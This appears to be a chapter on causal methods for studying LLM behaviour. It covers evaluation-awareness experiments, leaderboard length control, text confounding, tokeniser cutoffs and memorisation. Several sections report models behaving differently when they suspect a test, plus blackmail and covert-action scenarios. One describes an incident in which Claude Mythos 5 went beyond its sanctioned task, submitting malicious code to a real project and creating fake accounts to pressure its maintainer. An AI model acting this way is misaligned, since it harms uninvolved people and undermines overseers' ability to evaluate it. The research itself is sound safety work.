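Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, controlled the wording more tightly in a pilot. They wrote 20 requests in two versions each. Before each request, they stated that it was part of an internal safety evaluation, that a user had sent it in a live interaction, or that it was a standalone request, and they kept the rest of the introduction the same. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refused 59.3% of the time after the evaluation statement, 55.0% after the live-use statement and 47.5% after the neutral one. Someone comparing only the neutral and evaluation statements would have attributed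 the full 11.8-point difference to the model recognising a test, but mentioning a live user raised refusals by 7.5 points on its own.

Three other models, from the Mistral, Phi and Llama families, refused 9 to 20 points less often under evaluation than in supposed live use. The OLMo-3 base model, from which the instruction-following version was trained, also refused less often under evaluation, by 10.7 points, which suggests that later training reversed the direction in OLMo. The contrast between families is less secure, because most of it disappeared when Burnat and Davidson switched from an automated judge that looked for help with the harmful task to one that looked for unsafe content. They left it for later work to compare the effect of the statement with that of the two wordings, which would serve as a paraphrase baseline.

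### Difference-in-differences for a mediator

When a notice changes a model's refusals, it may do so by leading the model to write in its reasoning that it is being tested, or by some other route. In the first case, the written remark is a mediator. Jonnalagadda tried to measure how much of the effect passes through this remark by applying a form of difference-in-differences to Qwen3-235B's answers to safety prompts.

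Each prompt ran once with a plain system prompt and once with the notice. Let $\Delta R$ be the change in refusal between the two runs: 1 if only the notice run ended in refusal, −1 if only the plain run did, and 0 otherwise. On "flipped" prompts, the model remarked on a test only when the notice was there. On "silent" prompts, it made no such remark in either run. The estimate is the difference between the two average changes:

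$$\widehat{\text{DiD}} = \overline{\Delta R}_{\text{flipped}} - \overline{\Delta R}_{\text{silent}}$$

The silent prompts are supposed to show how the notice affects refusals other than through the model's remark. The identifying assumption, the counterpart of parallel trends, is that refusals on the flipped prompts would have changed by as much as they did on the silent ones if the model had not made the remark.

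| Sample | Flipped prompts | Change in refusal | Silent prompts | Change in refusal | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63 | +0.238 | 62 | +0.016 | +0.222 |
| New prompts | 100 | +0.200 | 92 | +0.217 | −0.017 |

The first estimate was about 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 42.9. Jonnalagadda then preregistered a replication on new prompts, with a rule for when to treat the first result as a false positive. The replication's interval ran from −17.5 to +13.9 points, so the first result counts as a false positive under that rule, but the interval doesn't exclude a moderate effect in either direction.

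Results for the flipped prompts were almost the same in both samples. The estimate collapsed because the notice raised refusals on the silent prompts by 22 points in the second sample but barely changed them in the first. The original finding therefore depended on 62 comparison prompts on which the notice happened to have little effect. It also depended on which remarks counted as recognising a test, since an earlier definition had produced no reliable effect in the same data.

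A successful replication would not have established mediation either. The model's response to the notice determines which group a prompt falls into, whereas in the earlier example of a rewritten system prompt, users belonged to the website or the phone app before the rewrite. Jonnalagadda points out that a latent decision to refuse could produce both the remark and the refusal. With one run per condition, some prompts also fall into one group by chance and would fall into the other on a second run.

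Another result in the draft would show a notice working without any remark. On 65 silent safety prompts, the notice cut Opus 4.7's refusals from 58.5% to 24.6%. But in a separate experiment with the same notice and 125 safety prompts, Opus 4.7's refusal rate did not change. Jonnalagadda attributes the discrepancy to averaging over other kinds of prompt, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because those 125 prompts were all about safety.

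### Editing the reasoning or the weights

It is hard to tell whether a model's own remark about being tested affects its behaviour, because no experimenter assigned the remark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff assigned such remarks themselves in *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour* (2026). According to Jonnalagadda's summary, on which this account relies, they stopped eight open-weight reasoning models partway through their reasoning, inserted or removed sentences about being tested, and let the models continue. They used four benchmarks, covering safety, alignment, dilemmas and political opinions, with 500 prompts each.

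They measured the change in the models' answers with Cohen's ω, where 0.1 is conventionally a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Inserting a sentence had an effect of at most 0.06, and removing one had an effect of at most 0.12. They also sorted unedited runs by whether the model had raised the possibility of a test unprompted, much as Anthropic did. Answers in the two groups differed by at most 3.7 percentage points, but ω reached 0.31 because it gives more weight to changes in rare answers.

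This design removes the selection problem, since the text before the edit is the same in both versions. However, it identifies the effect of a sentence in the reasoning, which may differ from the effect of recognising a test. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and deleting the sentence would then leave the recognition in place. An inserted sentence may also fit the preceding text so badly that it has no effect on the model's behaviour.

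The small effects may not extend to other behaviours. Jonnalagadda reports that *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found a causal effect of such reasoning on covert actions, which a model hides from the people it works for. Blackmail is closer to covert action than to an answer about politics, so the work by Knecht and colleagues does not refute Anthropic's interpretation. A direct test would cut each blackmail run just after the model states its conclusion, swap "real" for "evaluation" or the reverse, and let the run continue. The swap would not change what the model does in the invented example above.

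Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, edited weights instead of text. They collected passages in which three reasoning models suspected a test, and trained a probe to distinguish the activations in these passages from those in ordinary reasoning about a task. They then added a multiple of the probe's direction to, or subtracted it from, the 800 rows of weights most closely aligned with that direction. In QwQ-32B, adding the direction raised the share of replies that showed awareness of an evaluation from 17.7% to 57.9%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.8%.

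To measure behaviour, they asked the models to use a document tool for 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript, and counted how often the models called it. These are the rates for tasks that named a real institution:

| Model | Awareness subtracted | Unedited | Awareness added |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

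In QwQ and Distill-Qwen, increasing awareness of being tested led to more harmful compliance, the opposite of what one would expect from the blackmail scenario. In Qwen3, subtracting awareness doubled compliance. Abdelnabi and Salem infer that a latent suspicion of being tested had been lowering the unedited model's compliance. But adding awareness did not lower it further, which is odd if they are right.

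Another possible explanation is that the probe's direction encodes caution as well as suspicion of a test, so subtracting it removes both. In several of the published training passages, the model both suspects a test and decides to refuse. The subtracting edits could also be up to five times as strong as the adding ones, because their coefficients were limited to 0.35 and those of the adding edits to 0.07. Equally large edits in random directions would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the weights.

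Without any edit, all three models complied more often when the institution was invented. QwQ forged documents for places like "Test University" in 69.7% of cases, compared with 36.2% for real ones. An invented name hints at a test, but it also makes the forgery harmless. A model may be more likely to refuse if it expects to be graded, but less likely if it thinks nobody can get hurt.

### Replaying an incident

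The belief that nobody can get hurt featured in an incident in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

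Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation and ran the model in it again. As in the original, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, and its justifications were invalid. A natural explanation is that it attacked because it believed the targets were not real.

Researchers can test this in a replay by changing what they tell the model about the target. AISI found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Either the model's belief about the target did not affect the attacks, or the statement did not change that belief. The statement is false in a replay, so a model that is good at spotting tests may disregard it. Järviniemi and colleagues provide some evidence against this second explanation. The model frequently attacked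 even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. However, its answer to a separate question may not match whatever guides it during a task.

They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The selection problem in the blackmail comparison supports this advice. If a model can mention a simulation and then carry out an attack it would have carried out anyway, excluding those runs as unrealistic removes some of the most informative ones.

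Sorting runs by whether the model suspected a test may soon be impractical. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, only 20 of 500 runs would be free of this suspicion. If the model misbehaved in half of those 20, the standard error of the misbehaviour rate would be 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for the 107 "real" runs in the blackmail scenario. The 20 runs might also come from a few unusual scenarios, which would make the prompt itself a confounder.

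Researchers could still sort responses by whether the model concluded it was being tested, as Anthropic did, because a model can consider that possibility without accepting it. Notices telling the model that it is in a test would be less useful. They add little if the model already suspects a test, and a null result would not show that recognition is harmless. To create a contrast, researchers would have to reduce the model's suspicion, either by making tests more realistic, as Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to do, or by editing the model.

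## Statistical control for style in Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval

In language model research, adjustment is best known from leaderboards, which rank models by how often readers prefer their answers. Readers tend to prefer longer answers, so a model may rise in a ranking just by writing more. In the data behind Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers that were 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than their rivals won 67% of comparisons, while those that were 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's style control and length-controlled AlpacaEval used regression to remove this advantage. Chatbot Arena uses human readers, but AlpacaEval uses another language model, which receives the answers in its prompt, so their length is a prompt feature like those in the earlier sections.

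### Length in the Arena score

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, send a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$. If the answer of model $a$ appears on the left and that of model $b$ on the right, then

$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma(\beta_a - \beta_b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

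In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma(\beta_a - \beta_b + \gamma^\top z), \qquad z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_a - \ell_b}{\ell_a + \ell_b}.$$

Here $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers, $\gamma$ measures how much each difference matters to voters, and $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ are the answers' lengths in tokens. Dividing by the combined length makes a gap of 20 tokens count for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The other entries in $z$ compare the numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists.

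Suppose model $a$ wins 60% of its votes against model $b$, and its answers have 600 tokens while $b$'s have 200. Without the style terms, $\beta_a - \beta_b$ is the log-odds of 60%, which is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. The length entry is the difference in tokens divided by the total, $400/800 = 0.5$. If the length coefficient is 1, length contributes 0.5 to the log-odds, and $\beta_a - \beta_b$ falls to $0.41 - 0.5 = -0.09$. The regression then predicts that $a$ would win only 48% of votes if the answers were equally long.

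On the real data, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length mattered much more than formatting. An experimental chat version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick later dropped from second to fifth place under style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

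In the invented example, the two models never write answers of equal length, so their own contests provide no evidence of what would happen if they did. The prediction of 48% relies on a coefficient learned from other contests, and on the assumption that extra length helps every model equally. Comparing answers within length groups would have revealed this lack of overlap, which is not visible in the regression formula.

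The coefficient $\gamma$ may also overstate the effect of length. Because each model has its own $\beta$, the regression estimates $\gamma$ largely from contests in which a model writes more or less than it usually does, and a model's longer answers may also contain more substance. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer both longer and better. The regression would attribute this improvement to length and deduct too many points from models whose answers are long because they explain things well.

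### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that developers could easily exploit the judge's preference for length. When they told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, the rate rose to 64.3%.

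Their correction is a logistic regression with three terms:

$$\ln\frac{P(m \text{ wins})}{P(b \text{ wins})} = \underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x}_{\text{instruction}}$$

Dubois and colleagues divide the length difference by its standard deviation $s$ and apply the tanh function, so that a huge gap counts for little more than a large one. $d_x$ describes the difficulty of instruction $x$. To obtain the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. With this control, the concise version of the baseline scored 41.9% and the detailed version 51.6%. The remaining penalty for concision may be partly justified, since concise answers may leave out something useful.

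Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which is suggestive evidence of an improvement (p = 0.07). The comparison was made before Arena introduced style control, so a higher correlation shows closer agreement with human voters, whose preference for length still affected the ranking.

Dubois and colleagues also attacked their own method by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the bad answers were now short, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The model's win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the inflated rate to 12.2%. An alternative method, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers, was even easier to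 exploit, with a gain of 40.8 points.

### Confounder or mediator

Li and colleagues call length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues treat it as a mediator, though they sometimes call it a confounder too. Their regressions are similar, but the two terms fit different questions.

If the question is how much length affects votes, the quantity of interest is $\gamma$. The quality of the model is then a confounder, because better models may also write longer answers, and the $\beta$ terms are there to adjust for it. If the question is how good a model is, the quantity of interest is $\beta$. The choice of model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the vote, so length is a mediator. With length in the regression, $\beta$ measures only the part of the model's effect that does not pass through length. Statisticians call this the controlled direct effect:

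$$\text{CDE}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(m, \ell) - Y(b, \ell)\,],$$

the difference in votes if both models had to write answers of length $\ell$. Dubois and colleagues aim for this effect, and acknowledge the assumption that people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. Someone choosing a chatbot may not want that, because the answers will differ in length when they use it.

Li and colleagues write that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". That may be true of which features count as style, but the order of events doesn't depend on interpretation, because a model has to be chosen before it can write an answer of any length.

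### Bad controls

Econometricians call a variable a bad control if the cause under study affects it. Adjusting for such a variable hides part of the effect, as with format in the first section, and can also create a difference that does not exist. In the invented example below, voters approve 80% of answers that contain an explanation and 40% of those that do not, regardless of length or which model wrote them. Both models include an explanation in half their answers. Model A always writes long answers, while model B does so only when it includes an explanation.

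| Type of answer | A: answers | A: approved | B: answers | B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with explanation | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Long, without explanation | 50 | 20 | 0 | – |
| Short, without explanation | 0 | – | 50 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

Models A and B have the same overall approval rate, but among long answers, voters approve 60 of A's 100 and 40 of B's 50, so B appears to be 20 percentage points better at equal length. The gap arises because all of B's long answers contain an explanation and only half of A's do. An estimate of the controlled direct effect is therefore valid only if the researcher also adjusts for everything that affects both length and votes.

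Scale AI's regression also adjusts for the time each answer took to load, which is a riskier control than length. Some models have a "thinking" version that reasons at length before answering, which makes it slower. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that unobserved confounders may be responsible. The reasoning itself may be one such confounder, since thinking versions did better on difficult prompts. If reasoning both improves an answer and delays it, adjusting for the delay removes part of the thinking version's real advantage.

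Scale AI concludes that thinking offers limited benefit in everyday conversation. Even before any adjustment, none of the three Claude models ranked higher with thinking than without it, so the conclusion doesn't rest entirely on the control. Adjusting for loading time widened the gap for all three.

Arena later added controls for emoji and tone. A language model sorted answers into five tone classes, from very negative to very positive. After adjustment, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat them 54% of the time. Arena attributes the second result to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. In those conversations the request is a confounder, because it causes both the harsh tone and the user's approval. Tone may also depend on quality, since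 an answer that solves the user's problem may sound more cheerful for that reason. Arena acknowledges that its analysis "remains observational" and that a positive tone may go together with better answers.

Style control is still part of Arena's method, according to its *FAQ*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records one exception. In August 2025, the leaderboard for models that search the web went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model by default, because style affected votes differently there. This is evidence against using a single $\gamma$ for every kind of conversation. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and it added two controls. One corrects for a tendency in these votes to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Both are safer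 controls than length, because the answers being compared can't affect them.

### Estimating isolated effects

Length and Markdown are easy to measure, but almost anything in a prompt could confound the effect of a feature such as a confident tone. Researchers who cannot rewrite the prompt and rerun the model often adjust for a numerical summary of the rest of the text.

Lin and colleagues estimate the isolated effect with two prediction models. The outcome model, $\hat g(T, c)$, predicts the outcome from the feature $T$ and a summary $c$ of the rest of the text. The other model predicts the probability $\hat e(c)$ that a text has the feature. This probability supplies the inverse weights of the first section, now with a sign: $w$ is $1/\hat e(c)$ for texts with the feature and $-1/(1-\hat e(c))$ for texts without it. If the researcher wants the effect for the mix of texts in the whole collection,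 the estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\hat g(1, c_i) - \hat g(0, c_i)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\big(Y_i - \hat g(T_i, c_i)\big).$$

The first sum is the effect the outcome model predicts, and the second corrects it using the model's errors. The estimator is doubly robust, meaning it is unbiased if either of the two models is correct.

Suppose that, in the refusal example from the first section, the outcome model ignores format and predicts that the model under study will refuse 28% of all test prompts and 12% of all real-use prompts. The first sum is then 16 points, which is the misleading raw gap. For the 100 free-form tests, the outcome model predicts 28 refusals, but there were 10. This error of −18 has a weight of 10, so it contributes −180. The multiple-choice tests contribute $18/0.9 = 20$, which brings the total for tests to −160. The real-use prompts also contribute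 −160, so the correction is $-320/2{,}000$, or −16 points. The estimate is therefore zero, which is the true effect.

Double robustness does not help if the summary leaves out a confounder, because both models use the same summary. The assumption that the summary includes every confounder is the one most likely to fail. Lin and colleagues tested it on Amazon reviews, with an artificial outcome that depended on ten categories of words. As they adjusted for more of these categories, the estimates moved closer to the known effects.

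They also used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, where they could compare their estimates with a clinical trial, much as economists have checked adjusted estimates of job-training programmes against experiments. The 95% intervals for every summary included both the trial's result and zero. Compressing two of the richest embeddings to 200 numbers brought their estimates inside the trial's own confidence interval, which suggests that a less detailed summary can do better when overlap is poor.

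### Residualisation

Feldman and colleagues (February 2026) tried to avoid the conflict between detail and overlap by removing the feature from the embedding before adjusting for it. They predict each coordinate of the embedding from the feature and keep only the residual, the part the feature doesn't predict. They then predict both the outcome and the feature from these residuals, and estimate the feature's effect by relating the errors in predicting the outcome to the errors in predicting the feature.

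The researchers tested the method on texts that language models wrote with particular features in their activations strengthened. They compared texts in the top and bottom fifths for a feature's measured intensity. With simulated outcomes and a true average effect of 5, adjusting for the residuals gave much less bias than adjusting for the full embedding. But the researchers computed these outcomes from the residuals, so the test included only the kind of confounding that the method can handle.

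If a feature is either present or absent, the prediction of a coordinate from it is the group's average. Subtracting the prediction gives both groups the same average on every coordinate, which also erases average differences in real confounders. Suppose that confident prompts average 150 words and hesitant ones 50, that each extra word raises agreement by 0.1 percentage points, and that confidence has no effect. The raw gap in agreement is 10 points. After residualisation, length averages zero in both groups, so adjusting for it leaves the 10-point gap unchanged.

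Feldman and colleagues prove that if the outcome changes by at most $L$ for each unit of difference in the rest of the text, and the groups still differ by at most $\delta$ after adjustment, then the bias is at most $2L\delta$. In the example, $L$ is 0.1 points per word and $\delta$ is 100 words, so the bound is 20 points. The assumption most likely to fail is that $\delta$ is small. It is more plausible in their experiment than in collected prompts, because they kept only source texts that had produced versions in both groups.

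### Double machine learning

Double machine learning removes the confounders' influence from the feature, rather than the reverse. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, used it to predict which instructions help a model with which questions. They worried that people may write more complex instructions for harder questions, which would make complex instructions look harmful.

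They first turned each question and each instruction into an embedding and compressed it. For mathematics problems, this left a question summary $x$ of 40 numbers and an instruction summary $z$ of 15. They then predicted the model's score and the instruction summary from the question, and related the two sets of errors:

$$Y - \hat m(x) = \theta(x)^\top\big(z - \hat e(x)\big) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat m(x)$ is the predicted score, $\hat e(x)$ is the predicted instruction summary, and $\theta(x)$ is the effect of the instruction, which can vary with the question. The predictions for each part of the data come from models fitted to the other parts, which prevents overfitting from biasing the estimate. Small errors in the two predictions have little effect on the estimate of $\theta(x)$ because they enter it only as products.

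Chen and colleagues tested how closely the ranking of predicted effects matched the ranking of actual effects on new questions and instructions, with 0 meaning no agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Double machine learning scored 0.061 on mathematics and 0.151 on data analysis, while an ordinary prediction model scored 0.044 and 0.135. The improvements were small, and both methods' predictions were weak. When the estimates guided a search for better instructions, the model solved 270 of 300 mathematics problems, two more than with the best competing method.

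Removing confounding by question difficulty is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the design already prevented that confounding. The mathematics data contain 37,185 results, which is 185 questions times 201 instructions, so every instruction was tested on the same questions. Performance also declined when Chen and colleagues kept 80 numbers for each question. They suspected a failure of overlap, but overfitting is a more likely reason because every question appeared with every instruction.

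Double machine learning would be more useful for logs in which people chose their own instructions. It assumes that the question summary captures everything that influenced both their choice and the score, which is the assumption most likely to fail in such logs. The results would also be hard to attribute to a named prompt feature. In the chart-drawing data, the first number in the instruction summary correlated only weakly with the strictness of the instruction's constraints (0.18) and with its content (0.14).

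### Sensitivity to unmeasured features

The data alone cannot show that an adjustment has included every confounder. With a sensitivity analysis, a researcher can calculate how strong an omitted feature would have to be to overturn the result. Lin and colleagues adapt a bound from econometrics:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D.$$

The first two quantities, the outcome model's mean squared error $\sigma^2$ and the average squared weight $\nu^2$, come from the data. They quantify the trade-off between detail and overlap, since a more detailed summary of the text usually lowers $\sigma$ but raises $\nu$. The researcher chooses the other two quantities to describe a hypothetical omitted feature. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variance in the outcome that it would explain, and $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which it would increase the average squared weight.

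Dividing the estimated effect by $\sigma\nu$ gives the robustness value, which is the value of $C_Y C_D$ at which the bias could cancel the whole effect. Suppose a study with the same mix of formats as the refusal example finds an effect of 10 percentage points, with $\sigma = 0.39$. The squared weights average 11.1, so $\nu$ is 3.33 and the robustness value is $0.10/(0.39 \times 3.33) = 0.077$. An omitted feature that explained 7.7% of the remaining variance in refusals and raised the average squared weight by 7.7% could account for the entire effect. If tests and real-use prompts were equally common in each format, $\nu$ would be 2 and the robustness value would rise to about 0.13.

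To judge whether such a feature is plausible, researchers can leave out a feature they know is important and measure how much explanatory power they lose. Lin and colleagues did this for one summary of the Reddit posts. They first dropped relevant word categories, such as exercise and healing, and then masked the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts themselves. Omitting something as strong as the masked information would still have left the estimated effect positive. However, the calculation covers only bias from omitted features, and the estimate's confidence interval already included zero.

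## A tokeniser's cutoff and the order of training data

Adjustment works only if the researcher has recorded the confounders. Regression discontinuity and difference-in-differences can work without that record because they rely on a known rule or sequence of events that determined which units received the treatment. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) applies regression discontinuity to the cutoff in a tokeniser, the program that splits text into the tokens a model processes. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applies difference-in-differences to the order of models' training data.

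The treatments in both studies are part of training, so editing a prompt cannot apply or remove them. But the studies show what the two designs require, which makes it easier to judge whether prompts could ever meet those requirements.

### How a tokeniser creates a cutoff

A tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary of subwords, which are strings of one or more characters. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model receives it as one unit; otherwise it may receive "he" followed by "llo". Lesci and colleagues asked how much including a subword in the vocabulary changes the probability that the trained model gives to its characters.

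Comparing strings inside and outside the vocabulary would not answer this question, because tokenisers select common strings, which models predict better anyway. Intervening directly on the prompt, for example by splitting "hello" into two pieces, fails too, because the sequence would be unfamiliar to a model trained only on the whole word.

The way tokenisers build their vocabularies offers a way out. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common method, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new subword. The order of the merges gives each subword $v$ a rank $\gamma_v$, and the tokeniser keeps the first $K$:

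$$W_v = \mathbb{1}\{\gamma_v \le K\}.$$

$W_v$ is 1 for subwords in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest. Developers set $K$ in advance, often at a round number such as 32,000, without regard to how well the model will predict any particular string. If $K$ is 32,000, the subwords ranked 31,990 and 32,010 are about equally frequent, but only the first is in the vocabulary.

Let $Y_v$ be the log-probability the model gives to the subword's characters, averaged over the contexts in which they occur. The identifying assumption is continuity: if inclusion had no effect, the average of $Y_v$ would change smoothly with rank, with no jump at $K$. The effect at the cutoff is then

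$$\psi = \lim_{k \to K^-}\mathbb{E}[Y_v \mid \gamma_v{=}k] - \lim_{k \to K^+}\mathbb{E}[Y_v \mid \gamma_v{=}k].$$

Too few subwords lie right at the cutoff to estimate these limits directly. Lesci and colleagues therefore took a window of 5,000 subwords around it and fitted

$$Y_v = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{\gamma_v}{1000} + \psi W_v + \eta_v.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ captures any gradual change with rank, $\psi$ is the jump, and $\eta_v$ is random error. The researchers built a vocabulary of 320,000 subwords and cut it off at about 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000, so they knew which subwords would have come next. Because developers rarely publish the ranking beyond the cutoff, the researchers also had to train their own models.

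### The size of the jump

The effects are in nats, the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural. A difference of $x$ nats multiplies the probability by $e^x$.

| Tokeniser | Model size (parameters) | Effect of inclusion | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 57 million | 2.88 nats | 17.8 |
| WordPiece | 57 million | 2.51 nats | 12.3 |
| BPE | 850 million | about 1 nat | about 2.7 |

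WordPiece, another common method, favours pairs that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. In the first row, the average log-probability at the cutoff was −7.72 with inclusion and −10.60 without. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 1 in 2,250 and 1 in 40,000.

A perfect model would show no effect, since the probability of a string should not depend on how a tokeniser splits it. An untrained model that assigns every subword the same probability shows a large effect, because it must predict two subwords instead of one when the string is split in two. With 32,000 subwords, the second prediction lowers the string's log-probability by $\ln 32{,}000$, or about 10.4 nats. In the 57-million-parameter model, the effect fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps but then slowly grew again, although one would expect training to shrink it steadily.

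*TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenisers, cites a causal finding that including a string in a tokeniser's vocabulary can raise the string's probability by up to 17 times. That figure comes from the smallest model in the study. The effect was much weaker at 340 million parameters and about equally weak at 850 million, so it may persist in larger models, but current commercial models are far larger than those tested.

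### Windows, local effects and interference

A narrow window contains few subwords, so the estimate is noisy, while a wide one relies on the straight line describing the trend well. Lesci and colleagues found that the estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 subwords and stable with at least 1,000 on each side. More flexible curves gave similar estimates but also fitted noise.

The design identifies the effect only for subwords near rank $K$. Lesci and colleagues think the effect extends further, because the fitted trend is almost flat. But a flat trend shows that log-probability changes little with rank on each side of the cutoff, within the window. It is weaker evidence about very common words, which appear so often in the training data that splitting them may matter less. The effect is smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000, where the strings near the cutoff are more frequent, which also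 suggests that splitting matters less for common words.

*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) describes two standard checks. The first is for a pile-up of units on one side of the cutoff, which would suggest that someone had manipulated the ranking. This check is useless here because every rank contains exactly one subword. The second is for jumps at the cutoff in characteristics that the treatment cannot have changed. String length would be a good characteristic to check for subwords, because a jump in length at $K$ could by itself produce a jump in probability.

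A harder problem is interference, where treating one unit affects the outcome of another. If "he" and "hello" are both in the vocabulary, the tokeniser encodes many occurrences of "he" as part of "hello". Lesci and colleagues excluded subwords nested in larger ones for this reason. Some interference remains, because including "hello" also gives the model less training on "he" and "llo", which it may need for other words.

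Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026), in *Causal Identification under Interference*, show that the usual formula still recovers an average direct effect if the treatments of the other units do not change abruptly at the cutoff. A fixed vocabulary size slightly violates this condition, because the vocabulary contains $K-1$ other subwords for the subword at rank $K$ and $K$ others for the subword at rank $K+1$. A difference of one subword in 32,000 should cause little bias unless that subword overlaps with the string being studied. Dal Torrione, Arduini and Forastiere (2024), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs Under Interference*, also find that the standard approach identifies an overall direct effect, provided that units affect one another only within known groups.

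The 2.88 nats are therefore best read as the effect of adding one subword to a vocabulary that otherwise stays much the same. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a positive effect could be a reason for developers to enlarge the vocabulary. The design does not support that inference, because adding thousands of subwords would also change how often the model sees the existing ones.

### Measuring memorisation from the order of the data

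Language models can memorise training text, sometimes well enough to reproduce it word for word. Lesci and colleagues define memorisation as the change in a model's log-likelihood for a text (the log-probability of the whole text) caused by training on that text. A high log-likelihood alone does not show memorisation, because a simple text may be easy to predict anyway. Measuring memorisation also requires an estimate of how well the same model would have predicted the text without training on it, which is not observed.

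Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint $c$, of texts the model trained on at step $g$. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from partway through training. Texts that the model never trained on have $g = \infty$. The estimator is

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big).$$

Suppose the average log-likelihood of one group of texts rises from −5,000 to −4,960 nats after the model trains on them, while that of the held-out texts rises from −5,100 to −5,070. The estimated memorisation is 40 − 30 = 10 nats. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would give 110 nats, but 100 of those were present before training because the held-out texts were harder.

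The parallel-trends assumption is that the texts from step $g$ would have improved by as much as the held-out texts did if the model had not trained on them. The design also assumes that training on a text has no effect before the step at which it occurs. Parallel trends are often doubtful, as they were in Jonnalagadda's study of test notices, where the model's own response sorted prompts into groups. Here, the developers shuffled the data before training, so the texts from any step are a random sample of the training set and there is no reason for them to improve at a different rate.

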